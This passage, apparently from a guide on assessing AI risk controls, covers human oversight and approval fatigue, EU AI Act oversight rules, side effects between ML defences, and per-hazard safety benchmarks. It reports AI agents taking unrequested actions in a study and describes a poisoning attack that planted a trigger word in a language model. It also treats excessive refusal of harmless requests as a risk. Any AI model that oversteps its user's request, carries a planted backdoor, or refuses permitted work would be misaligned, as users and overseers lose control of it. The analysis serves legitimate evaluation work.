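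Rejecting the AI's answer can also be a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's rejected its recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases (32%). When they accepted it, they were right 96% of the time. For this tool, a rule that encouraged clinicians to reject the AI's recommendation more often could easily have done harm.

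By contrast, radiologists had the skill to recognise errors made by an AI tool that detects fractures in children with brittle bone disease. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Most of the AI's errors were missed fractures. The count covers only cases on which several radiologists agreed, and one tired radiologist on a night shift would probably do less well.

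Even good reviewers cannot always make up for a system that makes more mistakes. In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI and a human as the first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. The final decisions were still less accurate with the AI first, at 81% compared with 85%, because at the chosen setting it wrongly flagged more healthy women.

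### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. An earlier figure was 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic attributes such habits to *approval fatigue*, in which people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to them.

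A high approval rate is a reason to suspect this, but it doesn't prove it. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user approves nearly all of them. Let *d* be the share of requests that a user should refuse, and *c* the share of those that she does refuse. Her correct refusals can't exceed her total refusals, which are 3% of all requests, so

> *c* ≤ 0.03 / *d*.

A user who approves 97% of permission requests catches at most 30% of the dangerous ones if one request in ten is dangerous. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, she could be catching all of them or none. The approval rate also leaves out actions taken without asking permission. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

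Measuring *c* directly requires planting requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

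Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers had caught six of those 116. At that rate, having a person also approve every action would add very little protection.

Anthropic was making the automatic check the default when it published these results, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own projects. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to be a strong control against dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live product.

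People do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 60% of those seven and let through 94% of the actions the task required.

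Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the better result. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants made 18 decisions, so they had less time to grow tired. More than one in three actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among many routine ones. People tend to stop looking for something they almost never find, which is a problem for human review because serious errors are usually rare.

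The 60% is an average over very different actions. Participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport 88% of the time, but an unrequested public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Many probably noticed that the call was unrequested but didn't mind. An approval may therefore reflect a preference rather than an oversight, so a team that wants to count missed errors has to define beforehand which approvals would be errors.

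Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, but blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan added later recruits only to this group, so chance differences between the groups may have affected the result. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a settings page full of "ask" rules restrains an agent.

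The way people review can also change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

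Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during those seven months of 2025, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response. The 37% is also far below the 97% for permission requests, perhaps because people set aside time for code review, whereas a permission request interrupts other work.

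Users give a more flattering picture when asked how carefully they check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers: 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

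These answers are weak evidence of what people do. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. People's accounts of when they pay attention are more useful for design. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent tries to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

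An agent should probably ask for approval where the user has information that the agent lacks, such as what she wants. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic. Some of these rejections must be requests for a better plan rather than discoveries of an error, but they show that people read the plans.

The pharmacy's stock management agent could follow the same principle. A pharmacist who has to approve 200 lines in every order will soon approve them all. If the software lets routine lines through and stops for her approval only when an order is unusual, with a message such as "This is 100 times last month's paracetamol", she has a good chance of catching the mistake.

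### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and for deciding who gets a loan. This complements the risk management that Article 9 requires. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The amount of oversight should suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

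The people who oversee the system must be in a position to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, the EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

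Critics object that a law can require effective oversight that no one is able to provide. Gaudeul and colleagues write that existing policies often assume human oversight will automatically counteract AI bias, and that their experiment overturns this assumption. Their participants had much of what Article 14 requires. They were experienced professionals who saw how each characteristic affected the grade, made the final decision themselves, and were warned that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. The generic AI still influenced their choices, and they rated it as no less fair than the fair AI.

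Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to create the conditions for effective oversight rather than assuming that reviewers can already catch errors, and it mentions automation bias by name. On one view, poor results therefore show that companies need to do more to meet the requirement, by giving reviewers better training, better interfaces and real authority.

Of these three remedies, interface design has the best support, since radiologists shown a bare answer or step-by-step reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those shown a ranked list. The evidence for training is weaker, because experience only partly helped the mammogram readers and the implicit association test had a modest and uncertain effect. Authority seems necessary but far from sufficient. The European professionals were free to ignore the AI and often did, but this did not remove its bias. Formal authority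 may also mean little to an employee who expects her employer to dislike the result.

The reply is therefore convincing for errors that a trained person can see in a single case, such as a misread scan or an order for far too much paracetamol. It is much weaker for discrimination, because training a recruiter to look harder at one applicant doesn't give her the figures for the other 500.

Oversight of discrimination has to include those figures. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, calls for continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes, guidance on when to overrule the AI, and data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. The full report also recommends that systems let users justify their decisions to overrule. Article 14 allows all of this, since it requires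 effective oversight and doesn't say that the overseer must work case by case. A company that only has a person review each recommendation may be able to name an overseer in its paperwork without having reduced the risk.

### A test for a proposed reviewer

A team can decide whether a reviewer is a real control by answering five questions about one stated risk.

1. Would the error be visible in a single case? If it shows only across many cases, somebody has to compare outcomes instead.
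2. What can the reviewer see or find out that the AI can't, or how else can she check its answer?
3. How long does a proper check take, and how long does she have on the busiest day?
4. Can she stop or reverse the action before the harm occurs, and does her employer accept the delay?
5. In ordinary work, what share of planted errors does she catch, and what share of correct outputs does she wrongly reject?

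If the answer to any of the first four questions is unfavourable, the team should not count the reviewer as a control for that risk, although she may still be a control for another. The answer to the fifth is the number that a risk assessment needs. The test should include the end of a long shift, and the planted errors must never reach a customer.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 400 answers a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours, but the pharmacist works nine. Reviewing only the 40 answers about combining medicines would take her 80 minutes. She can look up the ingredients herself, and the software can hold those answers until she approves them, so for this risk the first four questions have favourable answers during her working hours. At night and at weekends, the chatbot would have to hold its answers until she returns or refer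 customers elsewhere.

The pharmacy then plants 50 unsafe combinations over several weeks, and she catches 40, or 80%. With so few trials, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, so a cautious assessment would assume she misses one in three. Reviewing single answers won't show her whether the chatbot's advice is worse in Spanish, so the pharmacy has to ask someone who reads both languages to compare a few hundred answers.

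## Checking what a control does to other risks

To check whether the pharmacy's chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish, somebody has to read a few hundred customers' chats, which gives one more person access to what customers wrote about their health. A team should look for such side effects before it adopts a control, because tests of a control often measure only the risk it is meant to reduce.

Unwanted effects come in three kinds, which call for different responses.

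| Effect | Pharmacy example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect on another risk | The overnight check requires the pharmacy to keep chats and phone numbers, so a prying employee finds more to read | Reduce the added risk or accept it |
| Conflict between two controls | The pharmacy deletes chats after an hour to protect privacy, so the overnight check has nothing to read | Change one control so that both can work |
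| Lost usefulness | The answer check takes 20 seconds, and some customers find that annoying | Weigh the loss against the benefit |

Refusing harmless requests can create a new risk or just make a system less useful, depending on what the user needed. If an image generator won't draw a dog, the user goes without a picture. But if a pharmacy's chatbot won't tell a customer the safe dose of a medicine, the customer has to guess, so the pharmacy should list excessive refusal in its risk register.

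### Overfitting and memorisation

The most systematic work on side effects comes from research on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans that applicants will or won't repay. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviewed how seven controls affect eight risks. Three are security risks. An attacker may manipulate an input so that the model misclassifies it (evasion), plant bad records in the training data (poisoning), or copy the model without permission. Four are privacy risks. An attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (*membership inference*), recover whole records, infer a sensitive attribute such as race, or learn a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of women in it. The eighth risk is discrimination.

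| Control | Risk it targets | An effect on another risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: train the model on manipulated inputs | Evasion | Membership inference becomes easier |
| Removing unusual training records | Poisoning | Discrimination can increase, because unusual records may come from minorities |
| Watermarking: plant odd records that the owner can later recognise in a copy | Copying | Most methods need a model that is open to poisoning |
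| Fingerprinting: compare a suspect model's behaviour with the original's | Copying | Some methods need a model that is open to evasion |
| Differential privacy: add noise in training to limit each record's influence | Membership inference and recovery of records | Accuracy can fall most for under-represented groups |
| Fairness training: make the model treat groups alike | Discrimination | Membership inference becomes easier |
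| Explanations: show what influenced each decision | Hidden discrimination | Copying becomes easier |

Duddu and colleagues suggest that two properties of models underlie these effects. One is *overfitting*, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. A model that gets 99% of its training records right but only 85% of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points.

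*Memorisation* concerns a single record. It is the difference that including record *i* in the training data makes to the model's chance of labelling that record correctly:

> mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* | trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i* | trained without *i*)

If a model has a 95% chance of predicting a record's given label when trained with that record and a 20% chance when trained without it, the record's memorisation score is 0.75. Rare and mislabelled records tend to score high because the rest of the data does little to help the model predict their labels. A model can memorise a few odd records and still do well on new data.

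The conjecture is that a control can change how much a model overfits or memorises, and that attackers exploit both. A control against one risk can therefore help or hinder an attack that the control's designers never considered.

### How adversarial training exposes training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise a disease from scans, and somebody finds that changing a few pixels makes it miss the disease. The hospital responds with adversarial training. For each training scan *x*<sub>i</sub> with label *y*<sub>i</sub>, the training program looks for the small change δ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the model to get the altered scan right:

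> minimise over θ: (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> loss(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> + δ), *y*<sub>i</sub>)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ε for the largest change the attacker may make. The model now has to fit each training scan and every altered version within ε of it, which gives individual scans more influence on where the model draws the line between sick and healthy. This makes its behaviour on training scans easier to distinguish from its behaviour on new ones.

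An attacker who has a patient's scan can exploit this difference by submitting the scan, perhaps with small alterations, and checking whether the model responds as it typically does to training data. If all the training scans came from patients at an HIV clinic, correctly identifying the scan as training data reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of adversarial training and found that all six made membership inference easier than on an undefended model. The size of the leak depended on how well the model's resistance carried over to new inputs, the size of the changes it had to withstand, and its capacity (roughly, its number of parameters). Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that more training data reduces the leak.

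How much the leak matters depends on the data. A company that trains a model on photographs of road signs loses nothing if an attacker learns which signs it used. The hospital should first ask whether anyone could alter its scans, then measure the leak before choosing adversarial training.

### Predicting an interaction and testing it

Duddu and colleagues turned their survey into a way of predicting effects that nobody had studied. The analyst looks for a factor that both the control and the attack involve, such as how differently the model treats two groups, and multiplies two signs:

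> effect of control on risk = (effect of control on factor) × (effect of factor on risk)

If the control reduces the factor (−) and the factor helps the attack (+), the risk should fall. When factors point in different directions, an expert has to decide which dominates. The method's predictions match most published findings, but this is weak evidence because its signs come from much of the same literature. Predictions of new effects are a better test, and Duddu and colleagues tested two.

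The researchers first predicted that fairness training would make people's records harder to recover, because it removes differences between groups that an attacker could use. They trained models on ten attributes from American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 attributes, the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training, so the training gave no added protection. Fairness training also lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%.

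The other prediction was that explanations would reveal facts about the training data. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to determine whether women made up half of the people in the data or only a tenth. With 15 attributes, the attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models leaked more information about the data.

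Explanations carry this information, but the experiment did not test whether they add to what the attacker could learn from the model's ordinary predictions. The expected decline in accuracy with more attributes was also inconsistent. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% with 35 attributes, but was at least 70% for the same network with all 42.

### What Amulet measured

Measuring such effects used to require combining separate research software packages. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a free Python library with one interface for attacks, controls and measurements covering the eight risks, and uses it to study three interactions in small classifiers.

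- Adversarial training had little effect on the inference of race or sex from census data. On photographs of faces, the attacker's accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one setting, but that model got only a third of manipulated faces right, so it was hardly a robust model.
- Removing up to 40% of the training records as outliers barely changed how closely a copy matched the original. On census data the two agreed 99% of the time throughout, while the original's accuracy fell from 85% to 78%.
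- As adversarial training became stronger, copies agreed more closely with the original on three of four datasets. On census data, agreement rose from 95% to 98%.

Waheed and colleagues take the last result as a sign that adversarial training may make copying easier. But this experiment compares stronger with weaker adversarial training and has no figure for copying an undefended model. In the outlier experiment, copies of an undefended census model agreed with it 99% of the time, higher than any figure with adversarial training. The two experiments had somewhat different baselines, so this comparison is rough, but it leaves in doubt whether adversarial training makes copying easier or harder.

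Many interactions remain unmeasured. Duddu and colleagues listed 14 pairs of controls and risks that nobody had explored. They tested two, and Waheed and colleagues tested two more. The other ten include the effect of differential privacy on copying. Amulet can't yet apply two controls during the same training run, so it can't test a model trained for both privacy and resistance to manipulated inputs. Controls can also conflict with each other, and Waheed and colleagues note that adversarial training can defeat fingerprinting methods that compare how two models treat borderline inputs.

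### Do the findings carry over to language models?

Some of the mechanisms also apply to generative models. Language models, for instance, memorise training data and can reproduce passages of it word for word. But Duddu and colleagues note that generative models tend to overfit little, so overfitting explains less about their side effects. Other side effects have little to do with memorisation or overfitting. For example, models are worse at recognising toxic text when their developers have filtered it out of the training data.

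Waheed and colleagues ran one test on a language model with three billion parameters. An attacker planted examples in its training data so that a nonsense word in a film review would make the model give the verdict the attacker wanted. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, though it is not designed to stop this kind of attack. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with the strictest privacy setting in the last column.

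| Planted records (of 67,349) | Ordinary training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 99% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 99% |

Limiting each record's influence does little when thousands of records train the model toward the same behavior. Privacy training appeared to stop the attack with 67 planted records but seemed to have no effect with 3,367, so a team that tested only one of these amounts would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The strict setting also lowered accuracy by five to eight percentage points.

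The broadest evidence comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 32 language models that developers had modified to improve safety, fairness or privacy with the unmodified versions, and measured risks other than the one each modification targeted. The modified model had a higher risk in 83 of 166 comparisons, a lower risk in 45 and no clear change in 38.

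These counts make many side effects look larger than they are. Any change that exceeded the random variation between five runs on the same prompts counted, so a 2% rise in agreement with stereotypes could be included. Results were also more evenly split among the 18 models that the researchers modified themselves, where 42 comparisons got worse and 37 got better, than among 14 that other developers had published, where 41 got worse and eight got better.

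Whether a control would raise or lower another risk was hard to predict. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, meant to improve safety, raised one privacy risk by 28% in a Llama model with one billion parameters and lowered it by 9% in one with eight billion. A method of editing out stereotypes raised the share of harmless questions refused by 20% in one model and 16% in another, while a different fairness method lowered it by 13% in a third. The study doesn't report how safety training affected refusals of harmless questions, although safety training seems the most likely to cause excessive refusal.

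Retraining of any kind may cause some of the change. In four cases where a risk had risen, Meng and colleagues retrained the original model on mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose less in the other two, so the controls themselves probably caused much of the increase.

A weak test can miss a side effect. After safety training, one Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information just as before. But when researchers prompted it with real names and email addresses from its training data, they extracted private information 60% more often than before the training.

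Findings on classifiers can therefore suggest what to check in a language model, but they don't reliably show what the check will find. Even the language models in these studies had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Meng and colleagues also left out filters and other software around the model, which is where a company like the pharmacy adds most of its controls. The team has to work out the side effects of those controls by looking at its own setting.

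### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, and within three weeks stopped the app from making images of people. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, including violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. It also wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, not just one ethnicity.

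Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, described two failures. The tuning meant to show a range of people did not account for requests that "should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting. As a result, the model changed who appeared in historical scenes, and some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. The model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

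In the first failure, a control meant to prevent unrepresentative images increased another risk by producing false ones. The control worked as intended only when the request didn't determine who the people were, and a request for a historical scene often does so without mentioning ethnicity. The refusals mostly made the system less useful, although refusing to depict a particular group can also be discriminatory. Raghavan didn't say which part of the tuning caused the refusals, or how often either failure occurred.

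A fairly small set of test prompts could have revealed both problems. It would have needed requests that don't specify what kind of people to show, requests that do, requests for historical scenes, and harmless requests that mention ethnicity, with a separate definition of a good result for each type. A test that only counted how many kinds of people appeared would have scored the historical errors as successes.

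Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red teaming, and says the app would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors. Google DeepMind's page for a later model, Nano Banana Pro, lists representation among the things the company tests, but neither page gives results.

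The original risk remained. In January 2026, Balestri requested 1,600 images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). Software classified 96% of the people as white and 94% as women. For OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, it classified 97% as white and 71% as men.

The software's estimates of race are crude, and direct measurements showed more variation in skin tone in Google's images than in OpenAI's. Balestri also used Google's developer interface, so the Gemini app may behave differently. The results show that a developer who builds on this model still has to deal with the problem the 2024 tuning was meant to solve, though they don't show what happened to that tuning.

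Google's image models did not stay overly cautious either. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro for images to support 30 false claims and got images for all 30. This shows that the model refused too few requests of this one kind. To judge whether a developer has set the right level of caution, an assessor needs the refusal rates for both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

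### A procedure for side effects

The check has four steps. The pharmacy can try them on one of its proposed controls, which is to have the chatbot ask each customer what else she takes.

To list the other risks a control could affect, the team starts with the risk register and goes through what the control changes: which data the system keeps, who can read it, what the system refuses, how long people wait, and what they do if they give up. People affected by the control may point out risks missing from the register.

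Assessors should predict the direction of each change and give a reason, which makes the prediction easier to check. They can also enter "unknown".

| Other risk | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reads a neighbour's chats | Higher | Each chat now lists all the customer's medicines |
| A customer gets no answer and guesses | Higher | Some will leave rather than answer a personal question |
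| Advice is worse in Spanish than in English | Unknown | The model may not recognise foreign brand names |
| A teenager asks how to get high on cough syrup | No change | The question about other medicines doesn't affect this |

**The pharmacy should test the effects that are likely or would be serious.** It can show the new question to a random half of its customers for two weeks. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 chats end without an answer in the old version and 140 in the new one. The question then leaves about 60 more customers per 1,000 without advice. To test the privacy risk, the pharmacy should have someone log in with an ordinary staff account and try to open a colleague's chats, because the concern is an employee with a valid password. Asking the chatbot for another customer's details would be a weak test of that risk.

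**The team should record any trade-off it accepts, including both the average effect and the effect on each group.** An average can hide a large loss in a small group. For example, differential privacy might lower a model's accuracy by two percentage points overall. If nine in ten patients belong to the majority and lose one point, the remaining tenth lose 11 points (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2).

The pharmacy's entry might read:

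When the chatbot asks about other medicines, about 60 more customers per 1,000 end up without an answer, mostly at night. These customers risk harm if they guess. The chief pharmacist accepts this risk because the question prevents unsafe combinations. The chatbot now gives the number of a 24-hour advice line before it asks.

The advice line is a new control, so the team has to check that someone answers it at night and that customers who leave the chat call it.

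## Testing a control against the named risk as well as the whole system

Suppose a supplier offers the pharmacy a filter for harmful messages and says it stopped 95.5% of the harmful prompts in a test. Before the pharmacy can use that figure, it has to find out what the supplier tested and which risks the figure covers.

The supplier may have tested a model on its own, a whole product with its filters and other software, or a product in use by real users. For any of these tests, it may have reported one overall result or a separate result for each risk.

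| What the test covers | One overall result | A result for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model answers 93% of test questions safely | The model approves 15% of unsafe combinations of medicines |
| The product | The finished chatbot answers 98% safely | The finished chatbot approves 3% of unsafe combinations |
| The product with its users | Two in 1,000 customers come to some harm after a chat | One in 2,000 customers takes an unsafe combination after a chat |

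People use "system-level" both for a test of the whole product and for a single overall score. A team that has tested its finished chatbot can therefore believe it has checked every risk when it has only an average score. The *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, separates the two. It lists bare models apart from complete systems, which may include filters, and grades both overall and for each hazard.

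### How an average hides a weak control

The supplier's test used 1,000 prompts on three kinds of harm.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Stopped | Missed | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Requests for private information | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Self-harm | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 955 | 45 | 95.5% |

The filter misses four out of five self-harm prompts. This barely affects the overall rate, because that rate weights each kind of harm by its share of the prompts:

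> 0.90 × 99% + 0.08 × 75% + 0.02 × 20% = 95.5%

With equal numbers of each kind, the same filter would score 64.7%. If the supplier swapped the numbers of insults and self-harm prompts, it would score 26%. If the supplier switched off self-harm detection, the original score would fall only to 95.1%.

The mix of prompts can also put the wrong product first in a comparison. Suppose a rival filter stops 94% of insults, 90% of privacy requests and 90% of self-harm prompts. Its overall rate is 93.6%, so it ranks below the first filter, although it is far better for a customer in crisis.

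If insults make up 90% of the harmful messages people send, as the supplier could argue, then 95.5% is a fair estimate of the share of harmful messages the filter stops. But that figure doesn't account for how severe each harm is. Self-harm prompts are 2% of this test and 36% of the misses.

One remedy is to give every hazard the same weight, so that the average no longer depends on how many prompts each hazard has. *DANGERLENS* (2026) reports an equal-weight average across eight kinds of hazard, along with the eight separate estimates. A very good result on one hazard can still offset a very bad one on another in the average, so a team with a particular risk in mind needs the separate estimate for that risk.

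That estimate can be rough. With four prompts stopped out of 20, the filter's true rate on self-harm could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Even if it had stopped all 20, the true rate could be as low as 84%. With 40 stopped out of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

> *n* ≈ 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

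prompts. For a rate near 20% and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 250 prompts on self-harm alone. They also have to differ from one another, since 250 rewordings of the same question mostly test that question.

### Counting false alarms

All 1,000 prompts in the supplier's test were harmful, so a filter that blocks every message would have scored 100%. *HINTBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with guard models, which judge whether content is safe. It tests whether they can spot risky behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Two guard models earned high overall scores largely by labelling nearly everything unsafe. They recognised only 7% and 14% of the safe records as safe.

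Many filters score each message and block those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless messages, so a fair comparison between filters holds the rate of false alarms constant. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each model's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items, and compares how much harm each model catches. A model that normally flags more than 5% of safe items can catch far less harm under this limit than at its usual threshold.

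Even a 5% false-positive rate may be too high when the risk is rare. Suppose ten of every 10,000 messages concern self-harm. A filter that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag eight messages correctly and about 500 wrongly. This may be acceptable if the filter only adds a helpline number to the reply. But if a nurse has to read every flagged message, she will spend nearly all her time on messages that don't concern self-harm.

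Sometimes no threshold works. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a company's test of Shieldstral, a general safety classifier, on biology requests. Given a random threat and a random benign request, the classifier rated the benign one as more dangerous more than half the time. This is a blog post about one classifier, but other teams can easily repeat the test. A filter that can't rank harmful messages above harmless ones for a particular risk is unsuitable for that risk, even if it works well on others.

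### What results by hazard show

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the MLCommons benchmark, which tests chatbots on 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate, privacy and suicide. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the family of benchmarks that grew out of it now has 59,624 text prompts and has covered 109 models.

Each grade compares the share of a chatbot's answers that break the benchmark's rules with the share for a reference system, which is based on the two best-scoring small open-weight models. A chatbot earns "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, "Very Good" if its share is up to half the reference share, and "Good" if the two shares are about the same. It gets "Fair" if its share is more than 1.5 times the reference share, and "Poor" if it is three times the reference share. The overall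 grade pools the answers on all hazards, so hazards with more prompts count for more, as in the supplier's test.

Because the grades are relative, a reader can't compare them across hazards. Suppose the reference system fails on 10% of self-harm prompts and 1% of hate prompts. A chatbot that fails on 6% and 2% gets "Good" for self-harm and "Fair" for hate, although it fails three times as often on self-harm prompts as on hate prompts. The pharmacy should therefore ask for the failure rates behind the grades.

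A deployer should also check that the benchmark covers the named risk. AILuminate has a category for specialised advice, including medical advice, but it mainly tests whether the answer carries a disclaimer. A chatbot that approves a double dose of paracetamol could therefore pass if it adds "ask your pharmacist if unsure". Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark does not test.

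Another weakness of the hazard grades is that the benchmark classifies each bad answer by the hazard in the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads to an answer that helps someone commit fraud, the failure counts as defamation. Ghosh and colleagues think errors by the software that judges answers are the largest source of uncertainty, and the resulting range can span more than one grade.

A newer benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), divides a single field, biology, much more finely. The researchers tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts, running each prompt ten times per model. Models should refuse 398 of these for ordinary users, because the answers could help someone cause a catastrophe or misuse legitimate research. They should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some come close to dangerous topics.

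The four most cautious models, all from Anthropic, refused 94% to 96% of the dangerous requests. But one theme, which the researchers keep secret for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the requests these models should have refused but answered. These four answered up to 83% of the prompts on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them.

These percentages imply that the theme has only about a dozen prompts, so the failure rate is imprecise. But if ten of 12 answers were wrong, the true rate would probably still be above 50%, which is a serious gap that can't be seen in the overall score.

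Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the dangerous requests than any other model, but it answered only 76% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless requests it refused were mainly on topics close to the dangerous ones, so a hospital laboratory that works on those topics would be refused far more often than a biology teacher would.

A model's rank can mislead as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam ranked second of 13 models on the dangerous BioTIER requests with a score of 64.6%, which means it failed to refuse about a third of them. The four best models in the study by Marshall and colleagues scored around 30 percentage points higher.

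Even mental health can be too broad a category to test as a single risk. The company Mpathic found that chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than conversations about eating disorders, where they missed subtle but critical signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Suicide risk can also be too broad. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test that counted only explicit encouragement would have shown the improvement but missed this problem.

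Overall scores are still of some use. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that models that did well on one of 18 categories of harm tended to do well on the others. However, which categories were hardest varied considerably between models, with agreement of 0.47 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team can reasonably use an overall score to drop the worst candidates, but it needs the results for each category to find the remaining ones' weaknesses.

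### Recommendations on biological misuse

In June 2026, Sudarshan and Righetti proposed seven changes to how developers report on their safeguards, in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. GovAI is a research centre on AI governance. Its recommendations ask developers to:

1. report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts
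2. report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do
3. judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model
4. specify how the safeguards will become stricter as the model becomes more helpful to an attacker
5. report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings
6. give vetted researchers access to more capable models
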